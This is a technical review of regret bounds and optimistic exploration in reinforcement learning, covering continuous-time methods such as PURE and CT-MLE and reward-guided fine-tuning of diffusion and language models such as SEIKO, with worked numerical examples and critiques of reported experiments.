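Several members of the same group soon removed the factor for a related algorithm, CT-MLE, in *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). CT-MLE uses the same optimistic search with a different confidence set. It keeps the models that give the observed sequence of states a probability close to the highest possible, so it needs no drift readings. Its regret bound depends only logarithmically on T if the gaps between measurements are small enough. The total number of measurements grows as T², up to logarithmic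 factors, so doubling T roughly quadruples it.

The main reason is that CT-MLE's theory caps the total reward of a run at 1. If the model is wrong about one short interval, the run may end up somewhere completely different, but the total reward can change by no more than 1. The expected loss from each interval depends on how much the predicted distribution of the next state differs from the true one, and these losses add up without compounding. PURE's proof has no cap and converts distance between paths into lost reward at a fixed rate, so the loss in its bound keeps growing as the paths separate.

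The two results use different scales, since PURE allows a run's total reward to reach T. If rewards are divided by T to meet CT-MLE's condition, the learner needs T times the precision. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the number of measurements by 16, which is still far less than 1,190.

But CT-MLE assumes that the reward is known. In the CT-MLE paper, Zhao and colleagues call the extension to an unknown reward a nontrivial challenge and leave it for later, so the exponential remains in the case that PURE was designed for. They also measure complexity with a different kind of Eluder dimension, defined for distributions over states at any time up to T, and they bound it only for densities of a special squared form. For other systems it might grow with T, perhaps quickly, which would undo some of the improvement. They report no experiments and give no efficient way to run the search.

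Results for discrete-time systems also suggest that the exponential is avoidable. In *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (2020), the bound grows as H³ in the horizon H, under a condition on the total cost of a run. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) also has a polynomial dependence, which it attributes to not assuming that the system forgets its past within a run. With stable policies, the dependence could probably become logarithmic, which fits the contrast between paths that separate and paths that converge.

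There is some evidence in the other direction. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) studies learners that estimate the value of each action and then take the one with the highest estimate. Their regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of runs, much slower than PURE's √N, but the bound is exponential in T. The paper gives an example in which these learners' regret does grow exponentially with T, so the bound must be exponential under the paper's general conditions. However, the example has an unbounded drift, which PURE's assumptions exclude, and it doesn't show that every algorithm's regret must grow exponentially with T.

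Zhao and colleagues don't prove a lower bound on the number of measurements in PURE's setting, so the exponential may be due to their proof more than to the problem. Such gaps are common. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings, and they concentrate on problems with finitely many states and actions. Given CT-MLE, someone will probably find a better bound for bounded rewards, though it would still depend on the Eluder dimension.

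### Fewer updates and fewer runs

PURE-base performs its joint search in every round and takes only one measurement per run. Zhao and colleagues give two more efficient versions, one that searches less often and one that takes more measurements per run.

PURE-LowSwitch keeps its current policy, fₙ and rₙ until the squared error of fₙ exceeds the best fit's by more than 5c_F, or that of rₙ exceeds the best fit's by more than 5c_R. It then searches again. The bound on the gap keeps the same order, and the number of updates is at most a constant times (d_F + d_R)·log N.

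When PURE picks fₙ, the squared error of fₙ is within c_F of the best fit's. To exceed the limit of 5c_F, fₙ must do clearly worse than the true drift on the new data, which means its real errors add up to at least c_F. But the real errors over the whole experiment add up to at most a multiple of d_F c_F log N, so this can happen only about d_F log N times. The same reasoning applies to the reward.

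With N = 1,000, Eluder dimensions that sum to 10, and the constant set to 1, this comes to about 70 updates instead of 1,000. If the dimensions sum to more than about 145, the theorem no longer guarantees fewer updates. The learner still has to find the best fit after every measurement to check the threshold, but it does the much harder search for the most favourable combination less often.

PURE-LowRollout takes m measurements in each run, so it needs only N/m runs for N measurements. But measurements from one run resemble each other, so they give less information than measurements from separate runs. Zhao and colleagues express this with a coefficient C, which compares, in the worst case, a candidate's average squared error at a random time in a fresh run with its expected error at the next measurement, given the earlier ones. If every measurement is as good as one from a fresh run, C is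 1. In general, the bound on the gap grows by a factor of √C. It also gains a term proportional to m/N, because a bad policy now uses up a whole run of m measurements before PURE can replace it.

They calculate C for one example, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which noise pushes a particle around and a force of strength u pulls it back towards zero:

dx = −u·x dt + √2 dw

The learner knows these dynamics, and the reward is αx with α unknown. If one measurement finds the particle near zero, a measurement soon afterwards will probably find it there too. All the candidate rewards nearly agree at that point, so the second reading adds little. For evenly spaced measurements,

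C ≤ 1 + m / (2T·u_min)

where u_min is the weakest pull allowed. A stronger pull makes the particle forget its position faster, and a longer run spreads the measurements out.

With T = 10 and u_min = 1, taking 20 measurements per run gives C ≤ 2. Matching the main term of PURE-base's bound then takes up to twice as many measurements in total but only a tenth as many runs. At 200 measurements per run, C can be as high as 11, so the learner could need eleven times as many measurements, while the number of runs would fall only to about an eighteenth. Under the bound, the number of runs never falls below a twentieth of the original, however many measurements each run includes. Extra measurements are therefore worthwhile if running the system takes far more resources than measuring it, but only up to a point that depends on how quickly the influence of the system's past states fades. Zhao and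 colleagues give no value of C for anything more complicated than this process.

### Acrobot, Pendulum and Cart Pole

Zhao and colleagues tried the less demanding schedules on three standard simulated control tasks. The learner must hold a two-link arm upright in Acrobot, a single rod in Pendulum, and a pole on a cart it controls in Cart Pole. The motion had no random noise and the reward was known, so only the dynamics were uncertain. Each run lasted 50 seconds and gave 250 measurements. With time measured in seconds, e^(KT) is at least 5 × 10²¹, so the theorem has no bearing on results at this horizon.

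The baseline was ENODE, a method by Yildiz and colleagues that fits an ensemble of neural networks to the motion and trains a policy on it. PURE's version used the same networks and the same number of runs but updated less often, after batches that roughly doubled in size.

| Task | Runs in total | Updates with ENODE | Updates with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 87 | 20 | 6 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 6 | 3 |
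| Cart Pole | 80 | 25 | 6 |

Averaged over 20 repetitions, PURE reached the target with a quarter to a half of the updates, and training time fell by nearly half. This supports the idea that a learner can update its policy rarely without losing much. It is only a loose test of PURE-LowSwitch, because the experimenters fixed the update schedule in advance instead of updating the policy when the model stopped fitting the data.

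The schedule affected performance. On Acrobot, four updates with batches that tripled in size made the final performance unstable. Six updates with doubling batches solved the task, but ten with equal batches often failed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that poor early data made up too much of the training set when the batches were equal. They state that the budgets were the same, but the equal batches they list add up to 40 runs, against 80 for the other schedules, so that learner may have had less data.

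They also varied the number of measurements per run while holding the total fixed. Taking 500 or 1,000 per run led to low final rewards, and taking 250 saved little time compared with 125 because most of the computing went into training the policy. Taking more measurements per run saved more time in their image experiment, where generating samples was the slow part.

The experiments compare two greedy learners that update at different rates, so they don't test optimism. The algorithm in these experiments has no confidence sets or exploration bonus. It fits the dynamics and trains a policy on the fitted model, as ENODE does, and Iten and colleagues describe ENODE's approach as greedy.

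Iten and colleagues' own experiments are more relevant to that question. They compared COMBRL, which uses an uncertainty bonus, with greedy planning, again with a known reward, and COMBRL achieved higher final returns across a range of tasks. The gains were largest where rewards are sparse or the system has fewer motors than moving parts, as in Mountain Car and Cart Pole. Every method solved the simple pendulum task, and too large a bonus made performance worse. These results are reasonable evidence that optimism about unknown dynamics helps on hard control problems, but they come from adding a bonus to a single model, without the search over two sets that PURE's guarantee covers.

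## Which dynamics are unknown when a generative model is fine-tuned?

The exponential term in PURE's bound comes from having to learn a system's dynamics. A diffusion model's dynamics are already known, because anyone with the weights and the noise schedule can calculate the distribution of the next state before making any feedback queries.

For this reason, Zhao and colleagues assume "fixed, known dynamics" in their image experiment and measure only the reward, which makes PURE's confidence set for the dynamics unnecessary there.

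### The two roles of the drift

This is hard to see in PURE's theory because the symbol f stands for two things. In the theory, f is a fact about the outside world that the learner has to estimate. But Zhao and colleagues also list the denoising equation among the systems they cover, with the network's own drift as f. Taken literally, this means the learner estimates its own network from noisy readings. With σ = 0.5 and readings 0.01 apart, it would need 2,500 readings at one point to reduce the typical error in each coordinate to 0.1, whereas evaluating the network once gives the drift exactly.

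In SEIKO, the learner changes the drift f. Fine-tuning also searches over drifts, but the learner could implement every drift it considers. The KL penalty limits that search, and its strength is a design choice. The radius c_F instead determines which drifts are still consistent with the data.

A separate team, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Score as Action*, keeps the two roles apart. Training a diffusion model starts from a noising process whose drift f₀ and noise scale g the designers pick. Running it backwards gives the denoising drift

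−f₀(T − t, x) + g²(T − t)·a

where a is the network's output. It estimates the score, the direction in which the log-density of the noised training data rises fastest. The action is a, and everything else in the formula is given.

Suppose f₀ = −x/2 and g = 1, and the sample is at x = 2. The denoising drift is then 1 + a, where a is the network's output. If tuning changes that output from −2 to −1.5, the drift changes from −1 to −0.5. We can therefore calculate, without any measurements, that over a step of 0.01 the sample moves by −0.005 on average instead of −0.01, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

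Pre-training estimates the unknown score of the training data, and the estimate may be poor. But the tuned model's samples come from the network as it is, errors included, so a poor estimate adds no uncertainty about how the model will behave.

Even when the dynamics are known, a user can change them after fine-tuning by generating images with a different number of denoising steps. *Score as Action* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on one prompt, using 50 steps. The average score from ImageReward, an automatic rater, rose by 0.046 when images were generated with 50 steps but by less than 0.016 with 100, so switching to 100 steps lost about two thirds of the gain.

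In text generation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token appended. The only randomness is in the model's choice of token.

### From two sets to one

If the learner knows f, the set F contains a single function and PURE's joint search becomes

(πₙ, qₙ, rₙ) = the combination with the highest V(π, q, f, r′), for r′ in R

When the reward depends only on the finished sample, V is the average of r′ over the tuned model's samples. Estimating that average takes computing time but no feedback.

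Optimism about the reward alone is now enough. In the earlier example, a learner that was optimistic only about the reward used its best fit of p = 0.5 for the chance of reaching the rare state, so it valued option B at 0.50, below option A's 0.6. If it knows that p is 0.8, it values B at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so it tries B.

The dynamics need no confidence set even when the reader's mood changes, as in the framework of Kausik and colleagues. The text still grows by one token at a time, so the mood becomes part of an unknown reward that depends on the whole text. The dynamics would become unknown only if the reader wrote back.

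Knowing the dynamics doesn't make the reward easy to learn. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock whose transitions are fully known. With four digits and ten settings for each, a learner that hears a reliable click after every correct digit needs at most 40 tries. A learner that finds out only whether the whole combination is right may need 10,000. They prove that with feedback only at the end, every algorithm's regret grows exponentially with the number of digits. Even with the clicks, the regret bound for their two-set method, POR-UCRL, is exponential because the method learns the reward at each step separately.

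### Tools and users

A language model that uses tools does not write all of the text. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, reading the result and continuing, for up to six rounds. The next state includes the interpreter's output, which the model did not choose.

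The same code gives the same output, and the training process can run it as often as needed with very little time or compute. These dynamics are therefore effectively known to the learner, even if the model could never have predicted the output. Dynamics are unknown in practice when the learner can't generate next states easily and safely, which is usually the case with a customer, a live website or a laboratory robot.

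Training has to separate the tool's output from the model's own text. The simpler method trains on the whole exchange as if the model had written it, so the model also learns to predict the interpreter's output. Xiong and colleagues left that output out of the training loss. Their 7-billion-parameter Gemma model started at 77.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and 46.1% on the harder MATH set. The simpler method raised these scores to 81.7% and 48.9%, while leaving out the interpreter's output raised them to 83.9% and 51.2%. The other three models they trained showed the same pattern.

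This method becomes inaccurate when the user is unpredictable. It is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which infers the reward of an exchange from how much more likely the tuned model is than the reference model to write the same messages. Over several turns, the exact formula also includes a term for luck, which sums the value of the conversation after each outside reply minus its expected value just before. The term is zero for a code interpreter, whose output is predictable. If each of five user replies shifts the value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the term has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is large when a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Xiong and colleagues say that their loss is biased in such cases. They suggest training a separate network to estimate the values, but leave this to future work.

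### Theory with both parts unknown

The theory of this harder case is older than PURE. In most of it, a person compares two whole runs instead of scoring one.

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) assumes that each run has a hidden score, a weighted sum of d known features, and that the larger the difference in scores, the more likely the judge is to prefer the higher-scoring run. In each round, the learner discards every policy that another clearly beats, then runs the two remaining policies whose difference in score is most uncertain. The discarding is essential because, as Kausik and colleagues show, a learner that treats winning the comparison as its reward will pair a good policy with a terrible one so that the good one wins.

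With known transitions, the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues grows as d√N over N rounds, whatever the number of states and actions. With unknown transitions, the learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus that shrinks with the count. For runs of H steps with S states and A actions, the bound in their theorem becomes, up to constants and logarithms,

d√N + H²√(SAdN) + H^(3/2)·S·√(AdN)

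With 10 features, 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, this rises from 10√N to about 41,600√N. The formula in the same paper's abstract gives a smaller value, about 740√N. Under either formula, most of the total comes from the dynamics. Counting also doesn't work for conversations, because hardly any two are the same after a few turns.

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) replaces the tables with general classes of functions. Its algorithm, PbOP, keeps one confidence set for the judge's preferences and another for the transitions. It measures uncertainty about a pair of runs by the largest disagreement between any two preference functions in the first set.

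The transitions are more awkward. A learner normally cares about errors in the dynamics only where they change the predicted reward, and here it never sees a reward. PbOP therefore looks for the way of valuing the next state on which its candidate transition models disagree most, and uses that disagreement as the bonus. Its regret is at most of order

√(H·d_F·log M_F·N) + √(d_R·log M_R·N)

where d_F and d_R are the Eluder dimensions for transitions and preferences, and M_F and M_R are the effective sizes of the two classes. The explicit dependence on the horizon is only √H, with none of PURE's exponential. A likely reason is that the theory caps preferences and state values at 1, much as CT-MLE's theory caps the total reward.

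Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the case where preferences and transitions are both weighted sums of features. For any algorithm, regret on some problem grows at least as fast as the total number of features times √N. Some extra regret from unknown dynamics is therefore unavoidable, although the paper's upper bound may overstate it by a factor of √H.

More preference labels do not remove the need for runs to learn the transition dynamics. If the learner makes four runs at once and a person compares every pair, each batch yields six comparisons. For a fixed total number of runs, this halves the preference term of the bound but leaves the main dependence of the transition term unchanged. A project that can collect many ratings but few real conversations would still have too little data on how its users reply.

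Xiong and colleagues apply both confidence sets to language models in the theoretical part of their paper. One policy is the best according to the fitted reward and transitions. The learner chooses a second, exploratory policy to maximise the combined uncertainty about rewards and transitions relative to the first policy. They note that when the transitions are known, the transition part of this uncertainty is zero, and the remaining measure is similar to one already used for single-turn chat.

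Their regret bound again has one term for each unknown. The theoretical algorithm searches over both confidence sets for the exploring policy, but the experiments replace this search with a rule of thumb. Of 30 answers to each problem, 20 came from the latest model and 10 from the one before. Mixing the two models' answers makes the data more varied but doesn't estimate what the learner doesn't know, so the accuracy gains are not evidence for the theorem. Chen and colleagues describe their own algorithm as computationally inefficient.

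### An optimistic world model

Optimism about learned dynamics is most developed in practice for world models, which are networks that learn to predict what an environment will do next so that a policy can train on simulated runs. The usual approach fits the model to real data and treats its predictions as correct, so the policy can get stuck like the bandit learner that followed plain averages.

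Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, add a small bias to the fitting. They build on a principle from 1982 that chooses the model p with the highest

α·(value of the best policy under p) + (average log-likelihood of the data under p)

As in *Maximize to Explore*, a penalty for poor fit takes the place of the confidence set's hard limit, which leaves α to choose.

For large networks, the method adds one term to the training loss. After each imagined step, this term makes the transition slightly more likely in the model if the outcome was better than the learner had estimated, and slightly less likely if it was worse. For instance, if opening a door leads to treasure in some imagined runs, the model predicts treasure behind the door a little more often. The policy then tries the door in the real game, and the resulting data correct the model if there was no treasure.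 Another term keeps the model's predictions from becoming too certain.

The bias has to be tiny. Mete and colleagues use α = 0.0001, and performance collapsed at α = 0.1 on a sparse-reward balancing task. The guarantee for small problems holds only if α shrinks to zero at a suitable rate, so it doesn't cover the main experiments, which keep α constant.

The method was tested on Atari100K, a set of 26 video games with about two hours of play allowed for each. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. With the method, the average score rose from 97% to 153% for DreamerV3, a widely used world model, and from 76% to 81% for STORM, another world model. Training took 20% longer with DreamerV3 and 5% longer with STORM.

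The DreamerV3 average is misleading because two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 points gained. In Krull, the optimistic version's median score was lower than the original's (7,215 against 8,955), so a few exceptional runs must have produced the gain. The gain in Up N Down is more convincing because the median rose from about 14,000 to 51,000. Over all 26 games, the optimistic version had the higher mean in 14 and the lower in 11, and both versions scored zero in Freeway.

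The better evidence comes from games and control tasks with sparse rewards, where exploration should matter. In Private Eye, the optimistic version scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 after 40 million samples. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 with less data. The two performed similarly on most tasks in a simulated control suite, but the optimistic version did better on two with sparse rewards, Cartpole Swingup and Acrobot Swingup.

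This still differs from PURE's two-set problem because the new term applies optimism only to transitions, even though the world model also learns to predict rewards. A game also provides its score at every step, so the learner doesn't have to ration queries to an expensive judge.

### Which combinations have experiments behind them

| Setting | Dynamics | Reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models, in SEIKO and PURE's image experiment | Known | Learned from limited queries | Experiments on large models |
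| Language models with a code interpreter, in Xiong and colleagues | Deterministic and cheap to run | Automatic check of the final answer | Experiments on large models, without confidence sets |
| Language models talking to unpredictable users | Unknown | Learned from comparisons | Theorems only |
| Simulated control, in PURE and OCoRL | Learned | Known | Experiments on small systems |
| Games and simulated control, in Mete and colleagues | Learned, with optimism | Learned from free scores | Experiments with world models |

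None of these papers searches over both confidence sets with a large generative model. Image, protein and molecule generators have known dynamics, so they don't need a confidence set for the dynamics. But an assistant that learns from long conversations or acts on outside systems would need a model of how people and those systems respond. The theorems give a rule for exploring in that case, but none of these papers computes it at scale.

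## How is an optimistic reward used to fine-tune a diffusion model?

In SEIKO, Uehara and colleagues fine-tune the diffusion model on the optimistic reward r̂(x) + w(x), which can be evaluated and differentiated for any sample. The model has to learn to produce samples that have a high optimistic reward and still make sense.

The fluorescent protein in Uehara and colleagues' experiment has 237 positions with 20 possible amino acids at each, which makes more than 10³⁰⁸ sequences. Almost none would fold into a working protein, and every query on a useless sequence is wasted. They therefore assume that the true reward is 0 for anything the pre-trained model could never generate, and use that model as a guide to what is feasible.

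### One round of SEIKO

1. Generate new samples with the current model, which in the first round is the pre-trained one.
2. Query the true reward of each sample and add the results to all earlier labels.
3. Refit r̂ and w to the whole set.
4. Tune the diffusion model on r̂ + w, with one KL penalty of weight α for moving away from the pre-trained model and another of weight β for moving away from the previous round's model.

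The last step makes no queries. However many samples the tuning simulates, the fitted functions score all of them.

The theory makes one query per round, but the experiments use batches. For images, the four rounds had 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 queries, so more than half of the 15,360 labels went to samples from a model that SEIKO had already tuned three times. (For PURE's image experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the same image model and the same 50 denoising steps but allowed 19,200 queries.)

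SEIKO computes w either from the last layer of the reward network or from several networks fitted to resampled data. The theory requires w to be a valid bound with high probability, but only on feasible samples.

### What the penalties charge for

SEIKO computes the penalty on the model's distribution by comparing whole denoising paths, because nobody can calculate the exact probability that a diffusion model produces a given image.

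In a step of length δ, the tuned and pre-trained models each draw the next state from a normal distribution with variance σ²δ. The centres of the two distributions differ by (f − f_pre)·δ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, which here is |f − f_pre|²δ/(2σ²). Adding up the steps gives

KL between paths = average over runs of ∫₀ᵀ |f − f_pre|² / (2σ²) dt

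plus a term for any change in the distribution of the starting noise. If σ = 1 and tuning shifts the drift by 0.5 throughout a run of length 1, the divergence is 0.125. With α = 0.5, the charge is 0.0625 units of reward. The other penalty has the same form, with the previous round's drift in place of f_pre.

Penalising the divergence between paths leads to the same distribution of finished samples as penalising the divergence between the samples themselves. The divergence between paths is the divergence between finished samples plus the average divergence between paths that lead to the same sample. The reward depends only on the finished sample, so changing the paths to a given sample would increase the penalty without increasing the reward. The best tuned model therefore changes only how often each sample appears.

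### Differentiating through simulated denoising

Once the computer has drawn all the noise for a run, denoising computes the finished sample deterministically from the network's weights. The chain rule then gives how a small change in any weight affects the final score.

To make one update, SEIKO simulates a batch of runs and adds up both penalties along each one. It scores the finished samples with r̂ + w and subtracts the penalties. It then works backwards through all the steps to find how each weight affected the result, and adjusts the weights to raise the average result.

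For a small example, let every run start at 0 and last one unit of time, with σ = 1 and a drift θ that never changes. The finished sample is θ plus standard normal noise. The pre-trained model has θ = 0. Suppose the optimistic reward is 0.5x, α is 0.5 and β is 0. The objective is then

0.5θ − 0.5·θ²/2

Its derivative is 0.5 − 0.5θ, so the updates raise θ until it reaches 1.

Uehara and colleagues also derive the best drift in general:

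f* = (α·f_pre + β·f_prev)/(α + β) + σ²·∇v/(α + β)

Here f_prev is the previous round's drift and v(t, x) is the expected optimistic reward, after penalties, from state x at time t onwards. The first term averages the two reference drifts, and the second pushes the sample towards states with higher v. In the small example, ∇v is 0.5, so f* is again 1.

This method needs the gradients of r̂ and w. Uehara and colleagues mention PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that needs only the scores, as an alternative for this step.

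The backward pass needs the intermediate results of all 50 steps, which take up a lot of memory for Stable Diffusion. Uehara and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the full network, and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. They also stopped each backward pass after a random number of steps between 0 and 50, so an update covers only about half the run on average and no longer follows the exact gradient.

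Long backward passes can also make training unstable. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of predicting the finished image from a half-denoised one. Differentiating through two further denoising steps gave better results than a one-step guess, but training became unstable with four steps. The paper's method, SQDF, takes one denoising step and then uses a consistency model, a network trained to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single step.

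SQDF keeps SEIKO's fitted reward and bonus. In a rerun of SEIKO's image task, it reached slightly higher scores than SEIKO, and its images matched their prompts much better. Some of SEIKO's weaknesses may therefore come from how it solves the update and have little to do with optimism. The comparison doesn't isolate the solver, though, because SQDF also reuses old samples and gives less weight to early denoising steps.

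*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) instead turns the update into a regression. The method simulates a run, takes the gradient of the reward at the finished sample and carries it back through the pre-trained drift to every earlier step. This gives the direction of a small change at each step that would raise the final reward. The network then learns by least squares to shift its drift in that direction. The method was designed for a fixed reward, and r̂ + w is fixed while SEIKO tunes the model, so SEIKO could use it for this update.

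### The distribution that each round aims for

If the solver finds the exact optimum, Theorem 1 of the SEIKO paper gives the new distribution of finished samples:

pᵢ(x) ∝ exp( (r̂ᵢ(x) + wᵢ(x)) / (α + β) ) · pᵢ₋₁(x)^(β/(α+β)) · p_pre(x)^(α/(α+β))

To see why, let m(x) be the right-hand side, scaled to sum to 1. The objective is the average of r̂ᵢ + wᵢ − α·log(p/p_pre) − β·log(p/pᵢ₋₁) over samples from p. Collecting the logarithms gives a constant minus (α + β)·KL(p‖m), which is largest when p = m.

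If a model can produce only two designs, and α = 0.5 and β = 0 in the first round, the formula multiplies each design's original share by exp((r̂ + w)/0.5).

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Share before tuning | 90% | 10% |
| Fitted reward r̂ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Uncertainty width w | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight with the bonus | 0.9·e^1.2 = 2.99 | 0.1·e^2.4 = 1.10 |
| Share with the bonus | 73% | 27% |
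| Share without the bonus | 92% | 8% |

In a batch of 500 queries, B would get about 135 with the bonus and 42 without it. Greedy tuning therefore still collects data on B, unlike the bandit learner that followed plain averages. The KL penalty preserves some of the pre-trained model's variety, which provides some exploration even without the bonus.

The bonus has a larger effect when α is small. At α = 0.05, B's share is 1.5% without the bonus and 99.99% with it. The optimistic model would then use nearly all its queries on B, although A has the higher fitted reward.

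### Why impossible samples stay impossible

If p_pre(x) is 0, the single KL penalty in the first round keeps p₁(x) at 0, however large the bonus is. The second round multiplies powers of p₁ and p_pre, so p₂(x) is also 0, and by the same argument x has probability 0 in every later round.

This protection is weaker in practice. A diffusion model adds normal noise as it generates, so it gives most nonsense a tiny but nonzero probability. With α + β = 0.01, fine-tuning multiplies a sample's probability by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, relative to a sample whose optimistic reward is lower by 1. If r̂ + w is badly wrong about some very unlikely samples, a weak penalty may not stop the model from generating them.

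The formula also rules out good designs that the pre-trained model never learned to produce. For proteins, Uehara and colleagues trained that model on 33,637 variants of a single fluorescent protein, so their search is limited to what the model learned from those variants.

### When the starting noise stays fixed

Theorem 1 assumes that fine-tuning can also change the distribution of the starting noise. Uehara and colleagues keep that distribution fixed for simplicity when they describe the solver. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the closed form then generally fails, because the finished sample still depends on the starting noise.

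Suppose the runs in the small example start from a standard normal distribution instead of from 0. The pre-trained samples then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. With an optimistic reward of 0.5x and α = 0.5, the closed form multiplies their density by eˣ, which moves the mean to 2. But tuning the drift alone moves each run by 1 regardless of its starting point, so the mean reaches only 1. If the denoising process added no noise, the penalty would prevent any change.

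*Adjoint Matching* fixes this with a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much noise at the start of the run that the finished sample retains no information about the starting point. The noise fades to zero towards the end. Fine-tuning has to use this schedule, but afterwards the model can generate with any other. The ideal schedule is infinite at time 0, so *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) recommends clipping it there and taking smaller steps for accuracy.

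The bias is probably small for SEIKO's protein and molecule models. They reverse a standard noising process that erases nearly all trace of the original sample, so the starting noise and the finished sample are nearly independent. The image experiment used the DDIM sampler, which people often run with no added noise. Uehara and colleagues list 50 steps for it but no noise level, so it is hard to know how closely their image model followed the closed form. The support argument holds either way, since tuning the drift only reweights paths that the pre-trained model could already take.

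### The schedule averages all the rewards so far

For the regret guarantee, the weight on the previous model has to rise from round to round:

β = α(i − 1) in round i

The theorem as printed is off by one round, but its proof uses this version. The first round has only the penalty for diverging from the pre-trained model. By round ten, the penalty for diverging from the previous model is nine times as heavy as the penalty for diverging from the pre-trained one.

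With this schedule α + β = α·i, and the closed form becomes

pᵢ ∝ exp( (r̂ᵢ + wᵢ)/(α·i) ) · pᵢ₋₁^((i−1)/i) · p_pre^(1/i)

Suppose that the previous model was p_pre times the exponential of the average of the first i − 1 optimistic rewards, divided by α. Raising it to the power (i − 1)/i turns that average into the sum of those rewards divided by i. The new factor adds the latest reward, also divided by i, and the powers of p_pre add up to 1. So

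pᵢ(x) ∝ p_pre(x) · exp( (average of r̂ⱼ(x) + wⱼ(x) over rounds 1 to i) / α )

Storing every old r̂ and w, averaging them, and tuning with a single penalty of weight α would give the same distribution, but the penalty towards the previous model requires storing only one old model. In online optimisation, the approach is called dual averaging or follow-the-regularised-leader. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) develops it for reinforcement learning alongside mirror descent, which penalises distance from the latest policy.

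Averaging makes an early overestimate fade gradually. In the A and B example, suppose the labels from the next batch show that B is poor, so B has r̂ = 0.3 and w = 0.1 from round two onwards, while A's optimistic reward stays at 0.6.

| Round | Average optimistic reward of B | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 8% |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 7% |

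If SEIKO used only the latest reward, B's share would fall to 7% in round two, or about 35 of 500 samples from that round's model. With averaging, about 71 of the 500 are B, so about 36 more queries go to a design already shown by the data to be poor.

In return, averaging can cancel random errors in r̂. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) restates a theorem by Vieillard and colleagues for a related algorithm that penalises distance from the previous policy. The theorem's error bound depends on the average error across all rounds, so errors in opposite directions offset each other. If the errors in four rounds are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.05.

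SEIKO's errors are unlikely to be independent, because each round refits r̂ to a dataset that includes all the old labels. In the last round of the image experiment, nearly half the labels were old. If the errors of any two rounds had a correlation of 0.8, averaging four of them would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.1 to 0.092. *StaQ* (2025) raises this concern about reinforcement learning with reused networks and overlapping data, and tests it in simple environments where the exact errors are known. The averaged error fell below the latest error as the number of iterations grew. This is encouraging, but averaging can't cancel exploration bonuses as it can random errors, because all bonuses raise the reward estimate.

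Uehara and colleagues don't appear to follow the schedule in their experiments. They list one fixed value of β for each task: 0.01 for proteins, 0.002 for molecules and 1 for images. With α and β both fixed, the closed form gives recent rounds more weight than old ones. If α and β are equal, each round counts half as much as the next. If α is tiny compared with β, the rewards of successive rounds nearly add up instead of averaging. With β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.05 in each of four rounds then multiplies a sample's relative probability by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, compared with e⁵, or about 150, after one round.

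### A short proof of the regret bound

Theorem 2 of the SEIKO paper judges a model p by its average true reward minus the penalty for leaving the pre-trained model:

J(p) = average of r under p − α·KL(p‖p_pre)

Write uᵢ = r̂ᵢ + wᵢ for the optimistic reward. As long as r̂ᵢ is within wᵢ of r,

r ≤ uᵢ ≤ r + 2wᵢ

Let Gᵢ(p) be J(p) with uᵢ in place of r, and let π be any competing model. The left inequality gives J(π) ≤ Gᵢ(π). The right one gives J(pᵢ) ≥ Gᵢ(pᵢ) − 2·(average of wᵢ under pᵢ). Together,

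J(π) − J(pᵢ) ≤ Gᵢ(π) − Gᵢ(pᵢ) + 2·(average of wᵢ under pᵢ)

If β were 0, pᵢ would be the model that maximises Gᵢ, so Gᵢ(π) − Gᵢ(pᵢ) could not be positive. With SEIKO's schedule it can be positive in a single round, but the closed form leads to

Gᵢ(π) − Gᵢ(pᵢ) ≤ α(i − 1)·KL(π‖pᵢ₋₁) − α·i·KL(π‖pᵢ)

When we add this up over K rounds, the negative term of each round cancels the positive term of the next. Only −αK·KL(π‖p_K) remains, and it is never positive. The average shortfall is therefore at most

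(2/K) · Σ (average of wᵢ under pᵢ)

As in PURE, the next queries go to samples from pᵢ, so a round with large widths also brings the labels that reduce them.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, the squared widths of all K rounds add up to about d², ignoring logarithms. The average width is at most the square root of the average squared width, so the average shortfall shrinks as d/√K. Doubling the number of features therefore requires four times as many rounds to reach the same average shortfall.

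The bound's hidden factors are large. With ten features and the constants in the paper's appendix, the bound is about 2.7 after 10,000 single-query rounds and 0.43 after a million. This assumes that the feature and weight limits, the noise level and λ (a small constant that stabilises the fit) all equal 1. The bound is therefore, like PURE's, of little help in choosing a budget.

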